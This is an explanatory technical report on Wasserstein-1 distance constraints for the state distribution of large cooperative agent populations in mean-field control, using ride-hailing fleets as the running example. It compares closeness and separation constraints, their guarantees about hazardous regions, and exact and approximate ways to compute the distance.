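# Wasserstein-distance constraints on the state distribution of a population of agents

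## Describing many agents by one distribution, and measuring distance between distributions

A Wasserstein-distance constraint is a safety rule for a large population of similar agents that follow the same policy. An agent is anything that occupies a state and chooses actions, such as a taxi with a position on a map, and a policy is a rule that turns the agent's situation into an action. The constraint compares the population distribution, the share of agents in each part of the state space, with a fixed reference distribution. The distance between the two must stay below a threshold if the reference is desirable, or above a threshold if it describes a situation to avoid. The distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass efficiently. The population model comes from mean-field control, which is used to choose one policy for a very large group of cooperating agents.

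Ride-hailing is the usual example. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that sends idle vehicles to places where it expects customers, while a regulator may require it to keep vehicles available across the whole service region. A policy that only chases demand will crowd the fleet into a few busy districts. The regulator's requirement concerns how the whole fleet is distributed, so no single vehicle can satisfy or violate it.

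### Why tracking every vehicle fails

If the map is divided into three cells, one vehicle has three possible states, two vehicles have nine joint states, and 1,000 vehicles have 3^1000, a number with 478 digits. A planner cannot list that many joint states, let alone find the best joint move for each. *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Pásztor, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) identifies this exponential growth as a common obstacle for methods that learn policies for many agents at once.

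If the vehicles are interchangeable, the planner can ignore their identities and count how many are in each cell. For 1,000 vehicles in three cells, this leaves 501,501 cases, which a computer can handle. With 100 cells, the number of cases has more than 140 digits, so counting alone does not make planning on a realistic map feasible.

Another option is to let each vehicle learn its own policy. In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this reduces the growth from exponential to linear in the number of vehicles. But each vehicle's environment then keeps changing because the other vehicles are learning too, and there is usually no guarantee that the separate policies will settle into a stable and good combination.

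Mean-field control takes the counting idea to its limit. It lets the number of agents m go to infinity and keeps only the shares:

μ(t)(B) = lim (m → ∞) of (1/m) × (number of agents whose state at time t lies in B)

for any region B of the state space. On the three-cell map, μ is three numbers that add up to 1, whether the real fleet has 1,000 vehicles or 100,000. Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, put the gain in these terms: the joint state space grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the dimension of the distribution does not depend on that number at all. In practice this means that the platform need not retrain its policy when the fleet grows or shrinks, and the 2025 ride-sourcing paper by Jusup and colleagues reports scaling to tens of thousands of vehicles.

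### What the model assumes

The construction assumes infinitely many identical, cooperative agents. Because they are identical, swapping two of them changes nothing. Cooperative means that they all pursue one collective reward and follow the policy.

The assumption of identical agents carries an implicit condition that each agent interacts only with the distribution of the others, never with particular individuals. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), a survey of the competitive version of the theory, states this condition explicitly. Under it, a taxi can slow down because its district is crowded, but not because a particular taxi is in front of it.

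The planner can therefore solve the problem for one representative agent, a typical vehicle that responds to its own state and to μ, and give the resulting policy to every vehicle. If the agents competed instead, the problem would be a mean-field game. Its solution would be a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone, though this may not be the best outcome for the group. Everything below concerns the cooperative case.

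These are strong assumptions for a real fleet, because drivers decline dispatches and a half-charged electric car is not interchangeable with a fully charged one. The 2025 paper explicitly assumes that vehicles are homogeneous and "fully compliant with the platform's dispatches".

### How the distribution moves

A single vehicle at state s(t) takes the action a(t) = π(s(t), μ(t)), where π is the shared policy. Its next state is

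s(t+1) = f(s(t), μ(t), a(t)) + noise

where f, the transition function, describes how the world responds. The population distribution appears inside both π and f, because a vehicle's choice and its progress through traffic may each depend on where the other vehicles are.

To get the next population distribution, take each place in turn, find the chance that a vehicle starting there ends up in region B, weight that chance by the share of vehicles now at the starting place, and add everything up:

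μ(t+1)(B) = ∫ P[s(t+1) ∈ B | s(t) = s] μ(t)(ds)

On a map of cells the integral is a plain sum. Jusup and colleagues abbreviate the whole operation as

μ(t+1) = U(μ(t), π, f)

which reads: the next distribution follows from the present distribution, the policy and the transition function.

In an example made for this report, the three cells are at positions 0, 0.5 and 1, and the starting distribution of vehicles is (0.6, 0.4, 0). In one step under the policy, half of the vehicles at 0 stay and half move to 0.5, while a quarter of the vehicles at 0.5 stay and three quarters move to 1. The cell at 0 keeps 0.3. The cell at 0.5 keeps 0.1 and receives 0.3, for a total of 0.4. The cell at 1 receives 0.3. The new distribution is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

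That calculation is deterministic, although each vehicle's own move may be random. If every vehicle at 0 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to move, exactly half of them move in an infinite population. This result holds only when the tosses are independent. Carmona and Laurière (2026) warn in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that common sources of randomness can keep a population correlated even in the infinite limit. For example, the effect of a rainstorm that slows every vehicle at once does not average out, so μ itself becomes random.

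### The Wasserstein-1 distance

The platform needs a number for how far a population distribution μ lies from a reference distribution ν0. Optimal transport gives one, and the idea goes back to a 1781 memoir by the mathematician Gaspard Monge. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) recounts that Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the least cost. Here, μ is the pile and ν0 is the ditch.

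A coupling of μ and ν0 is a complete plan for the move. Formally it is a joint distribution γ whose two marginals are μ and ν0. With cells it is a table of non-negative numbers, where γ(i, j) is the share of the total mass that goes from cell i to cell j. The entries in row i must add up to μ(i), since everything in the pile has to leave, and the entries in column j must add up to ν0(j), since the ditch has to end up exactly full. (Mass that stays in place counts as going from a cell to itself.)

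The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that the mass travels under the cheapest plan:

W1(μ, ν0) = minimum over couplings γ of Σ γ(i, j) × |x(i) − x(j)|

where x(i) is the position of cell i. On a continuous map an integral replaces the sum. No vehicle drives anywhere in this calculation. The plan is bookkeeping, a way of scoring the difference between two distributions.

Let the reference be the starting shares from above, ν0 = (0.6, 0.4, 0), and let the population be the shares after one step, μ = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). One valid coupling spreads every cell's mass in the proportions 0.6, 0.4 and 0, regardless of where the mass starts. Its average distance is 0.42. A better plan leaves the mass at 0 and 0.5 in place and moves the 0.3 at position 1 to position 0, for an average distance of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A third plan moves 0.3 from position 1 to 0.5 and another 0.3 from 0.5 to 0, for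 an average distance of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The second and third plans both attain the minimum, so the best plan need not be unique.

We can check whether 0.3 is the minimum by computing the area between the two cumulative distributions, which Chewi and colleagues prove equals W1 in one dimension. The cumulative distribution at a point is the total share at or to the left of that point.

| Position | Reference ν0 | Population μ | Cumulative ν0 | Cumulative μ | Gap |
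|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Each gap extends to the next cell, a width of 0.5. The area is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3, so W1(μ, ν0) = 0.3, and no transport plan achieves a smaller value.

W1 is measured in units of distance. If a map of length 1 represents 10 km, a W1 of 0.3 means that turning one distribution into the other takes an average move of 3 km per vehicle, counting vehicles that do not move. In two dimensions, W1 also depends on how distance on the ground is measured. Jusup and colleagues (2024) add the horizontal and vertical differences, while Pásztor and colleagues use straight-line distance. A move between opposite corners of a unit square has length 2 by the first method and about 1.41 by the second, so a threshold chosen for one is wrong for the other.

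W1 accounts for how far vehicles are from where the reference has them, which simpler comparisons ignore. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares, which equals the share of vehicles that would have to change cell. For the pair above it is 0.3. If the displaced vehicles had stopped at 0.5 instead of going on to 1, the population would be (0.3, 0.7, 0). Total variation would still be 0.3, but W1 would drop to 0.15 because the same vehicles would be half as far from where the reference has them. When two distributions do not overlap, total variation is 1 however far apart they are. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, does worse on the original pair. Measured from μ to ν0, it is infinite because the population has vehicles in a cell where the reference has none. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in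 Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example to justify using the Wasserstein metric for errors in learned models.

W1 is also a metric. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it is the same whichever distribution comes first, and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

### Lipschitz functions and entropy

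A function g is Lipschitz with constant K if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K × |x − y| for every pair of points, so its graph is never steeper than slope K. The function g(x) = 3x has constant 3, so its values at two points 0.2 apart differ by 0.6. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary in a continuous space has no such constant, because points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close while their values still differ by 1. W1 has a second formula that uses Lipschitz functions instead of transport plans.

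The definition also works for functions whose input is a distribution, with W1 in place of |x − y|. If such a function has constant 2, its values at the two distributions in the table differ by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Shannon entropy, H(μ) = −Σ μ(i) log μ(i), measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its cells, with empty cells contributing zero. With natural logarithms, the reference (0.6, 0.4, 0) has entropy 0.67 and the population (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) has entropy 1.09, just under the three-cell maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Entropy does not depend on which cell holds which share, so the mirror image of the reference, (0, 0.4, 0.6), also has entropy 0.67, although its W1 distance from the reference is 0.6. Any minimum entropy that admits the reference therefore also admits its mirror image, and cannot keep the population near the reference. A minimum close to log 3 does keep the population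 near the uniform distribution, because entropy reaches its maximum only when every cell has an equal share.

### Safety as a property of the population

Jusup and colleagues call a population distribution μ safe when h(μ) ≥ C, where the safety function h maps μ to a single number and C is a threshold. The condition applies at every time step. They contrast this with earlier work that limited the discounted sum of costs over time, so that many good steps could offset one very bad one.

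They judge the population rather than its members because following individual states and interactions is no longer feasible when the population is large. This loses nothing for rules about coverage or crowding, which concern the fleet as a whole. But it can miss violations of a rule that applies to each vehicle, such as one that no vehicle may ever enter a flooded underpass. If the distribution puts a share of 0.001 in the underpass, h(μ) may hardly change, even though one vehicle in a thousand is breaking the rule.

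The distribution also does not show which agents are in which state. A share of 0.3 in a risky cell at every step could mean that all vehicles take turns there, or that the same 30 per cent never leave, and μ is the same in both cases. If the vehicles are delivery robots that wear out in the heat, this difference determines whether any of them fail. A guarantee about μ also does not automatically hold for a finite fleet. The fleet's actual shares fluctuate around the limit, so a policy that is safe in the limit can still break the constraint, as Fu and Dubey stress.

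## Two forms of the constraint, and what each guarantees about a risky region

The rule h(μ) ≥ C does not specify what h should measure. A planner who has a reference distribution ν0 and measures distance with W1 can keep the population near a good reference or away from a bad one. Jusup and colleagues give both versions in an appendix to their 2024 paper. The formulas differ only in sign, but they protect a particular place very differently.

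### Closeness and separation

Jusup and colleagues write h_C(μ) = h(μ) − C for the slack, the amount by which h(μ) exceeds the threshold C. The slack must be at least zero at every step from 1 to T. The starting distribution μ(0) must already be safe, because no policy can change it.

The closeness constraint uses the slack

h_C(μ) = C − W1(μ, ν0) ≥ 0

which is the same as W1(μ, ν0) ≤ C. (To match the general form exactly, take h to be −W1 and the threshold to be −C.) The separation constraint, which the paper adds in a short remark on avoiding risky distributions, reverses the signs:

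h_C(μ) = W1(μ, ν0) − C ≥ 0

In the three-cell example above, the population was at distance 0.3 from the reference. With C = 0.2 it fails closeness and passes separation.

The paper's general version of closeness allows other distances in place of W1, including Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation. The paper works out only the W1 case, because both W1 constraints have Lipschitz constant 1 and so meet a smoothness condition of the learning algorithm. Its simulations constrain entropy instead, so the claims below about W1 rest on proofs and small calculations, not on the paper's experiments.

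### Choosing the reference and reading the threshold

Jusup and colleagues suggest earlier studies, expert opinion or regulatory requirements as sources for ν0. A regulator might prescribe the share of idle vehicles in each district. For separation, ν0 could be a fleet's distribution during a past gridlock. The method extends directly to multiple constraints, so a planner can combine one desired reference with several risky ones.

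The threshold C is an average distance per agent. Jusup and colleagues represent Shenzhen as a unit square divided into 25 × 25 cells, each about 550 metres wide, so C = 0.04 corresponds to one cell width. A fleet satisfies the closeness constraint with C = 0.04 if every vehicle is one cell away from its reference position, or if 96 per cent of the vehicles match the reference perfectly and 4 per cent are a full map width away.

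If the threshold C is too large, the closeness constraint excludes nothing and the separation constraint cannot be satisfied. Suppose the map is the interval [0, 1]. If ν0 is uniform on [0, 0.5], the farthest possible population has everyone at 1, at a distance of 0.75, so closeness with C = 0.75 excludes nothing. If ν0 is instead a point mass at 0.5, meaning that all agents are at that one point, no population is farther than 0.5 from it, so none satisfies separation with C = 0.6. ν0 itself always satisfies closeness, though passengers may carry vehicles away from ν0 faster than any policy can send them back.

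### What closeness implies for a hazard

Let R be a hazardous region and δ any positive distance. Take the cheapest plan for turning ν0 into μ, and look only at the mass that ends up in R. Some of it may have started within δ of R. That part cannot exceed the mass that ν0 has there. The rest, a share m, started farther away and travelled more than δ, so it alone adds at least m × δ to the average distance. The whole plan has an average distance of at most C, so m is at most C/δ. Adding the two parts gives

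μ(R) ≤ ν0(points within δ of R) + C/δ

This holds for every δ, so the planner can use whichever gives the lowest figure. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) describe the Wasserstein distance as mass times distance moved, so under a fixed limit, mass can move farther if less of it moves. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the same rate, with the mass that can move a distance Δ under a limit r falling as r/Δ.

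The next example is not taken from a paper. Let ν0 be uniform on [0, 0.5], let the hazard be R = [0.9, 1], and set C = 0.05. The nearest reference mass is at 0.5, which is 0.4 from the hazard. With δ = 0.4, the first term is zero and the second is 0.05/0.4, so at most 12.5 per cent of the agents can be in the hazard. A larger δ does not help, because going from 0.40 to 0.41 adds 0.02 to the first term and subtracts only about 0.003 from the second.

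The true worst case is a little lower, because the bound treats every displaced agent as if it had started exactly 0.4 away. The cheapest way to fill the hazard is to take the agents nearest to it and stop at its edge, at 0.9. A share m fills the top m/2 of the reference interval, so its average trip is 0.4 + m/4. The limit is reached when

m × (0.4 + m/4) = 0.05

and the solution is m ≈ 0.1165, or 11.65 per cent.

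Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, solve the general version of this problem, which asks for the largest expected value that any distribution within a given transport distance of a baseline can produce. They prove that a second problem, a search over a single number, has the same answer. For the share of agents in a closed region R, their result gives

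worst case = minimum over δ of [C/δ + ∫ max(0, 1 − d(x, R)/δ) ν0(dx)]

where d(x, R) is the distance from x to the region. The simple bound counts all reference mass within δ in full, while this formula counts it on a sliding scale, from 1 at the hazard's edge down to 0 at distance δ. In the example the minimum is at δ ≈ 0.458 and again equals 0.1165.

How well staying close to the reference protects against a hazard depends heavily on how far away the hazard is. The table shows the same calculation for hazards at three distances, along with the threshold that would limit the share of agents in the hazard to 1 per cent, assuming that the interval represents 10 km.

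| Hazard | Gap to the reference | Worst share at C = 0.05 | C needed for a 1% share | The same C on a 10 km map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1] | 0.4 | 11.65% | 0.0040 | 40 m |
| [0.7, 0.8] | 0.2 | 20% | 0.0020 | 20 m |
| [0.5, 0.6] | 0 | 44.7% | 0.000025 | 25 cm |

No fleet operator can keep vehicles within an average of 25 cm of a plan. Even the 40 m in the top row would require the whole fleet to follow the plan almost exactly to protect one distant district. Requiring agents to stay close to a plan makes sense when the overall pattern matters, as in service coverage, but it is a poor way to keep them out of a particular place.

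A direct cap on the share of agents in the risky region R limits that share better than a closeness constraint does. In Fu and Dubey's version, agents must reach a target region by a certain time, and at each step until then the share in the unsafe region must stay below a limit with a set probability. The cap has a drawback for the method of Jusup and colleagues, which needs a safety function that is Lipschitz in W1. On a continuous map, the share in R is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a whole fleet crosses the boundary. On a 25 × 25 grid, moving the whole fleet across one cell boundary shifts the distribution by 0.04 in W1 and changes the share by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 25, compared with 1 for the closeness constraint. A planner can lower the constant by partially counting agents in a buffer zone around R, with a weight that falls linearly to zero at the zone's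 outer edge. With a buffer of width δ, the constant is 1/δ.

### How little separation protects

Now let ν0 be a point mass at the hazard, which is at position 1, and require W1(μ, ν0) ≥ 0.5. The only way to transport μ to a point mass is to send every agent to that point, so W1 is the agents' average distance from the hazard. If half of the agents are on the hazard and the other half are at 0, the average distance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the population satisfies the constraint.

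If everyone is at 0.6 instead, every agent is 0.4 from the hazard, but the population fails because an average distance of 0.4 is too small. The constraint was supposed to protect agents from the hazard, yet it rules out this population and allows one with half its agents on the hazard.

A higher threshold helps only at a steep price. If the farthest point of the map is at distance D from the hazard, a share m on the hazard leaves an average distance of at most (1 − m) × D, and so

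share on the hazard ≤ 1 − C/D

On the unit interval, holding that share to 1 per cent requires C = 0.99. The agents' average distance from the hazard must then be at least 0.99, which in practice means moving the entire population to the opposite end of the interval.

Separation is easier to defend when the danger is a pattern, and Jusup and colleagues write of risky distributions rather than risky regions. Even then, a population far from one bad pattern can still be bad. Suppose the risky reference has half of the vehicles jammed at 0.4 and half at 0.6. A fleet that piles up entirely at 1 is at distance 0.5 from this reference, the maximum for any population on the interval, yet its crowding is worse. A planner would have to list every bad pattern separately or add a closeness constraint.

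### Averaging two safe populations

Suppose two companies run fleets in the same city, and each fleet satisfies the same closeness constraint. The combined fleet then satisfies it too. For each fleet, the plan that moves its distribution to ν0 with the smallest average distance has an average distance of at most C. Combining the two plans, each weighted by its company's share of the vehicles, gives a valid plan for the combined fleet. Its average distance is the weighted average of the two fleets' distances, so the smallest average distance for the combined fleet is also at most C. The set of populations that satisfy closeness is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

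Separation generally lacks this property. Let the risky reference have half of its mass at 0 and half at 1, and set C = 0.5. A fleet entirely at 0 is at distance 0.5 from the reference and passes, and so does a fleet entirely at 1. Combine them in equal numbers and the result is exactly the risky reference, at distance zero. (The point-mass reference is an exception. There W1 is a plain average over agents, so mixtures of safe populations stay safe.)

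Convexity helps computation because an optimiser can move in a straight line between any two safe distributions without leaving the safe set. Under the separation constraint, the optimiser may have to go around a hole in the safe set, and it can get stuck on the side away from the best solution. Even if the safe set is convex, the search for a policy may not be, because the next distribution need not depend linearly on the policy.

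### Why not KL divergence or total variation

Total variation gives a simpler guarantee than W1 when only the share of agents in a region matters. If the total variation between μ and ν0 is at most 0.05, no region's share can exceed its reference share by more than 5 percentage points. This bound applies even to the hazard right next to the reference, where a W1 constraint with C = 0.05 allows a share of 44.7 per cent.

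Total variation ignores distance, so it penalises harmless differences. If the reference places vehicles exactly at ten taxi stands and each vehicle instead waits 50 metres down the road from its stand, total variation is at its maximum of 1, whereas W1 is 50 metres.

W1 is also insensitive to variation at small scales. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a rippled density on [0, 1], 1 + sin(2πnx). As n grows, its W1 distance to the uniform distribution goes to zero, because the excess mass at each crest only has to move a short distance to the next trough. Total variation stays at 1/π, about 0.32. A fleet that alternates between packed and empty streets could therefore easily satisfy a W1 constraint. The same paper also describes a case where W1 is the stricter measure, a distribution with a share 1/n of its mass at distance n and the rest at 0.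 As n grows, its total variation from a point mass at 0 shrinks to zero, but W1 stays at 1 because the distance grows as fast as the share shrinks. This cannot happen on a bounded map, where W1 is at most the map's diameter times the total variation.

A finite limit on the KL divergence from μ to ν0 rules out any mass where the reference has none, so a hazard that is empty in the reference would have to stay empty. But no policy can satisfy this constraint in the model of Jusup and colleagues if ν0 has an empty area. The vehicles move with Gaussian noise, which leaves some mass in every part of the map after a single step and makes the divergence infinite. Blanchet and Murthy raise the same problem for risk models, where two distributions can produce the same samples with high probability and still have infinite KL divergence between them. One could add a little mass everywhere to ν0, but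 the guarantee would then depend on how much was added.

When a population violates the constraint, W1 still gives useful feedback to a planner who improves the policy in small steps, because it falls as the population moves closer to the reference, even before the two overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training generative models, shows this behaviour with two parallel lines. As one line slides towards the other, W1 falls steadily to zero, while total variation and KL divergence do not converge.

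### A limit at every step or a limit on the total

The older alternative is to limit the discounted total cost, so that good steps can offset a bad one. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, require

c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + … ≤ 0

where c(t) is the average cost per agent at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight. Their motivating case is a planner who divides a repair budget among damaged infrastructure after a disaster. Money spent does add up over time, so a limit on the total is natural there.

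The discounted limit is less natural for a hazard. With the earlier reference ν0 on [0, 0.5], a cost of W1(μ(t), ν0) − 0.05 and γ = 0.9, a population that matches the reference at every step has a total cost of −0.05/(1 − 0.9) = −0.5. If the entire population instead spends step 4 at position 1, inside the hazard, the total rises by 0.9⁴ × 0.75 ≈ 0.492 but stays below zero. The discounted limit therefore allows a step in which every agent is in the hazard, while the closeness constraint never lets the share of agents there exceed 11.65 per cent.

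Mondal and colleagues prove a theorem about finite populations for their formulation. A policy that respects the limit for infinitely many agents may exceed it for N agents, and the reverse can also happen. They therefore solve the infinite problem with a slightly stricter limit and prove that the resulting policy respects the original limit for N agents. Both the tightening and the loss of reward shrink in proportion to (√|X| + √|U|)/√N, where |X| and |U| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof requires a sufficiently large N, a policy that satisfies the limit by some margin, and a discount factor that is small enough relative to how strongly the agents affect one another. On a fine map, the tightening and the loss shrink slowly. With 625 cells and 10,000 vehicles, the state term alone is 25/100 = 0.25 before any constants.

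### Wasserstein balls in robust reinforcement learning

Most Wasserstein constraints in reinforcement learning use a ball of distributions to represent what the planner does not know. Abdullah and colleagues center the ball on a simulator's dynamics and train a policy against the worst dynamics inside it. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*, center it on the observed errors of a learned cost model and use the worst case to tighten safety limits for fast battery charging. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the easiest to confuse with the closeness constraint because it also concerns a ride-hailing fleet and uses W1, but its ball contains possible distributions of demand and travel times, not vehicle positions. In all three cases the policy must handle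 the worst distribution in the ball, whereas under a closeness constraint the policy itself produces the distribution and must keep it inside the ball. A larger radius therefore makes the robust problem harder and the closeness constraint easier to satisfy.

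## How Lipschitz duality makes the distance computable

To enforce either constraint, a planner has to compute W1 at every time step and for every policy under consideration. The definition is awkward for this, because it asks for the cheapest of all couplings, and on a 25 × 25 map a single coupling is a table of 390,625 numbers. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem gives an equivalent formula with only one number per cell:

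W1(μ, ν0) = maximum over φ of [Σ φ(i) μ(i) − Σ φ(i) ν0(i)]

Here φ can be any function with Lipschitz constant 1, or 1-Lipschitz for short. W1 is the largest gap between the average of φ over the population and its average over the reference. A function that attains this maximum is called a potential.

In the three-cell example, with cells at 0, 0.5 and 1, the function φ(s) = s has an average of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 over the population (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and 0.2 over the reference (0.6, 0.4, 0). The gap is 0.3, the same value as from the transport plans.

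### Why the two formulas agree

Half of the theorem takes one line. Take any coupling γ and any 1-Lipschitz φ. The rows of γ add up to μ and its columns to ν0, so

Σ φ(i) μ(i) − Σ φ(j) ν0(j) = Σ γ(i, j) [φ(i) − φ(j)] ≤ Σ γ(i, j) |x(i) − x(j)|

The left side does not depend on γ, and the right side does not depend on φ. Every 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every coupling. In the example, φ(s) = s gives 0.3 and one of the plans has cost 0.3, so both are optimal.

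Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, turn this into a test. If φ drops by exactly the distance travelled on every trip in a plan, the plan and φ are both optimal. The coupling with an average distance of 0.42 fails the test because it sends a share of 0.12 from 0 to 0.5, and φ rises by 0.5 over that trip when it should fall by 0.5. Multiplying this discrepancy of 1 by the share of 0.12 gives the excess of 0.42 over 0.3.

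It is harder to show that some φ always reaches the cost of the cheapest plan. On a map of cells, this follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. Suppose a contractor offers to do the move for a fee of φ(i) per unit collected at cell i and ψ(j) per unit delivered at cell j, where fees may be negative. The planner accepts only if φ(i) + ψ(j) is at most the distance from i to j for every pair, since otherwise making that trip without the contractor would be cheaper. By the theorem, the contractor can choose acceptable fees that bring in exactly the cost of the cheapest plan.

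That leaves two fee schedules, where the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula has one function. To merge them, raise each collection fee to the highest level the planner would accept:

φ*(i) = minimum over j of [|x(i) − x(j)| − ψ(j)]

Moving from one cell to another changes each term in the minimum by at most the distance moved, so φ* is 1-Lipschitz. Setting j = i gives φ*(i) ≤ −ψ(i), so the contractor loses nothing by charging −φ* for deliveries. With φ* alone, the contractor therefore earns at least as much as with the original pair, and the first half of the proof shows that earning more is impossible. The theorem also holds on a continuous map, but the proof needs more care with limits.

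### The potential as a risk score

The constraint W1(μ, ν0) ≤ C holds exactly when the average of every 1-Lipschitz function over the population μ is within C of its average over the reference ν0.

A vehicle's distance to the nearest charging station is one example, because it never changes by more than the distance the vehicle moves. With C = 0.05 on a map 10 km wide, the fleet's average distance to a station can exceed the reference's by at most 500 metres. The same bound holds for distances to hospitals, depots or anything else, and the planner does not have to list them in advance.

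A risk score with Lipschitz constant K can shift by up to K × C. Asadi and colleagues use this step to bound the harm from an inaccurate model. They divide the reward by its Lipschitz constant, apply the duality formula, and multiply the result by the constant.

The earlier worst-case formula for a hazard R also follows. The score in this case is the partial count with a buffer zone of width δ, which has Lipschitz constant 1/δ. The share of vehicles in R is at most the population's average score, which is at most the reference's average score plus C/δ.

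By duality, the separation constraint W1(μ, ν0) ≥ C requires only that the average of *some* 1-Lipschitz score differ by at least C between the population and the reference. That score may have little to do with the danger the planner wants to avoid.

### Exact methods for lines, rings and grids

On a line, a computer can apply the earlier formula for the area between the cumulative distributions in one pass through the cells. The same pass also gives the potential φ, whose slope is 1 wherever the reference has the higher cumulative share and −1 wherever the population does. In the three-cell example, the reference's cumulative share is never lower than the population's, so φ(s) = s.

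*An Empirical Comparison of GANs and Normalizing Flows for Density Estimation* (2020) recommends this formula for checking neural estimates on one-dimensional data. Its printed version adds up the gaps without multiplying them by the spacing between points, so it is correct only when the spacing is 1. It would give 0.6 instead of 0.3 for the three cells.

On a ring, such as an orbital motorway, mass can travel either way round. Cut the ring anywhere, let D(i) be the cumulative share of μ minus that of ν0 up to cell i, and let w(i) be the length of road from cell i to the next. Then

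W1(μ, ν0) = minimum over k of Σ w(i) |D(i) − k|

where k accounts for mass that crosses the cut. The best k is the median of the D(i), weighted by length. Suppose a road of length 0.5 joins the cell at 1 back to the cell at 0. The differences are −0.3, −0.3 and 0, their median is −0.3, and W1 is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The new road halves the distance because the surplus at 1 can now reach 0 directly.

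In two dimensions there is no such shortcut, but on a grid the dual formula is a linear programme. Its unknowns are the values φ(i), and its constraints are the Lipschitz conditions. A 25 × 25 map has 625 unknowns and 195,000 pairs of cells.

With city-block distance, which Jusup and colleagues use, the condition on φ needs to be imposed only on neighbouring pairs of cells. There are 25 × 24 = 600 horizontal pairs and as many vertical ones. Any two cells are joined by a route through neighbours whose steps add up to exactly the distance between them, so if φ changes by at most 0.04 on each step, it also satisfies the condition for those two cells. The 1,200 constraints on neighbouring pairs therefore imply the other 193,800, and a standard solver can handle the smaller problem easily.

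This reduction fails for straight-line distance because the neighbour conditions let φ differ by 0.08 between diagonally adjacent cells whose centres are only about 0.057 apart. The reduced programme would still compute the city-block W1, which can be up to 1.41 times the straight-line value.

The solver computes W1 exactly on the grid, but the grid only approximates the vehicles' positions. Moving a vehicle to the centre of its cell can shift it by up to 0.02 along each axis, or 0.04 in city-block distance. The computed W1 can therefore be off by up to 0.04, even if the reference is already defined on cells. This error could be as large as a threshold of C = 0.04, so a planner who wants a limit that tight needs a finer grid.

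### Entropy-regularised transport

For larger grids, a common approximation adds a penalty to the transport cost. The penalty is ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan γ and the product coupling, which spreads every cell's mass in the reference's proportions. (This is about the entropy of the transport plan. Entropy constraints on the population are a separate matter.)

The penalty lets Sinkhorn's algorithm solve the problem. The algorithm starts with a table whose entries are exp(−distance/ε). It rescales each row so that the row sums equal μ, then rescales each column so that the column sums equal ν0. Rescaling the columns changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both steps until both conditions nearly hold.

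In the three-cell example, the resulting plan has an average distance of 0.30002 for ε = 0.1 and 0.338 for ε = 0.5. As ε grows, the plan approaches the product coupling, which has an average distance of 0.42. Each of these plans is a valid coupling, so its average distance is at least W1.

A popular correction removes that guarantee. The regularised cost of moving a distribution to itself is not zero, so researchers often subtract half of this cost for each of the two distributions. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) describe the corrected quantity, called the Sinkhorn divergence, in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* and note that it tends to W1 as ε goes to zero. For very large ε, it can be far too low. In the example, it tends to 0.42 − 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09 as ε grows, less than a third of the true distance.

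### Training a network as the potential

Grids become too large when the state has many components. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates, each divided into 25 intervals, needs about 244 million cells. Estimating the distance from samples avoids the grid but adds a sampling error. Mallasto and colleagues state that this error is of order N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, 10,000 samples give an error of about 0.05 in three dimensions and 0.22 in six.

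The alternative is to represent φ with a neural network and adjust its weights to widen the gap between its average over samples from μ and over samples from ν0. The method comes from Wasserstein GANs, image generators that learn by reducing an estimate of W1 between generated and real images, where the network is called the critic. The difficulty is keeping the network 1-Lipschitz. Without that constraint, training could widen the gap without limit by making the network steeper.

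Weight clipping, the original method, confines every weight to a small interval, such as −0.01 to 0.01. This limits the steepness of the network, but Korotin and colleagues point out that the resulting Lipschitz constant, K, is unknown. The network estimates K × W1, so the planner cannot recover W1 without knowing K.

A gradient penalty subtracts λ × (slope − 1)², averaged over points between the two sets of samples, from the training objective. The target slope is exactly 1 because the true potential has this slope along the lines on which the optimal plan moves mass. Those lines are unknown, so the method pairs samples at random and checks the slope at points between them. A variant penalises only slopes above 1. Both penalties are soft, so the network can exceed the limit wherever the gain in the objective outweighs the penalty.

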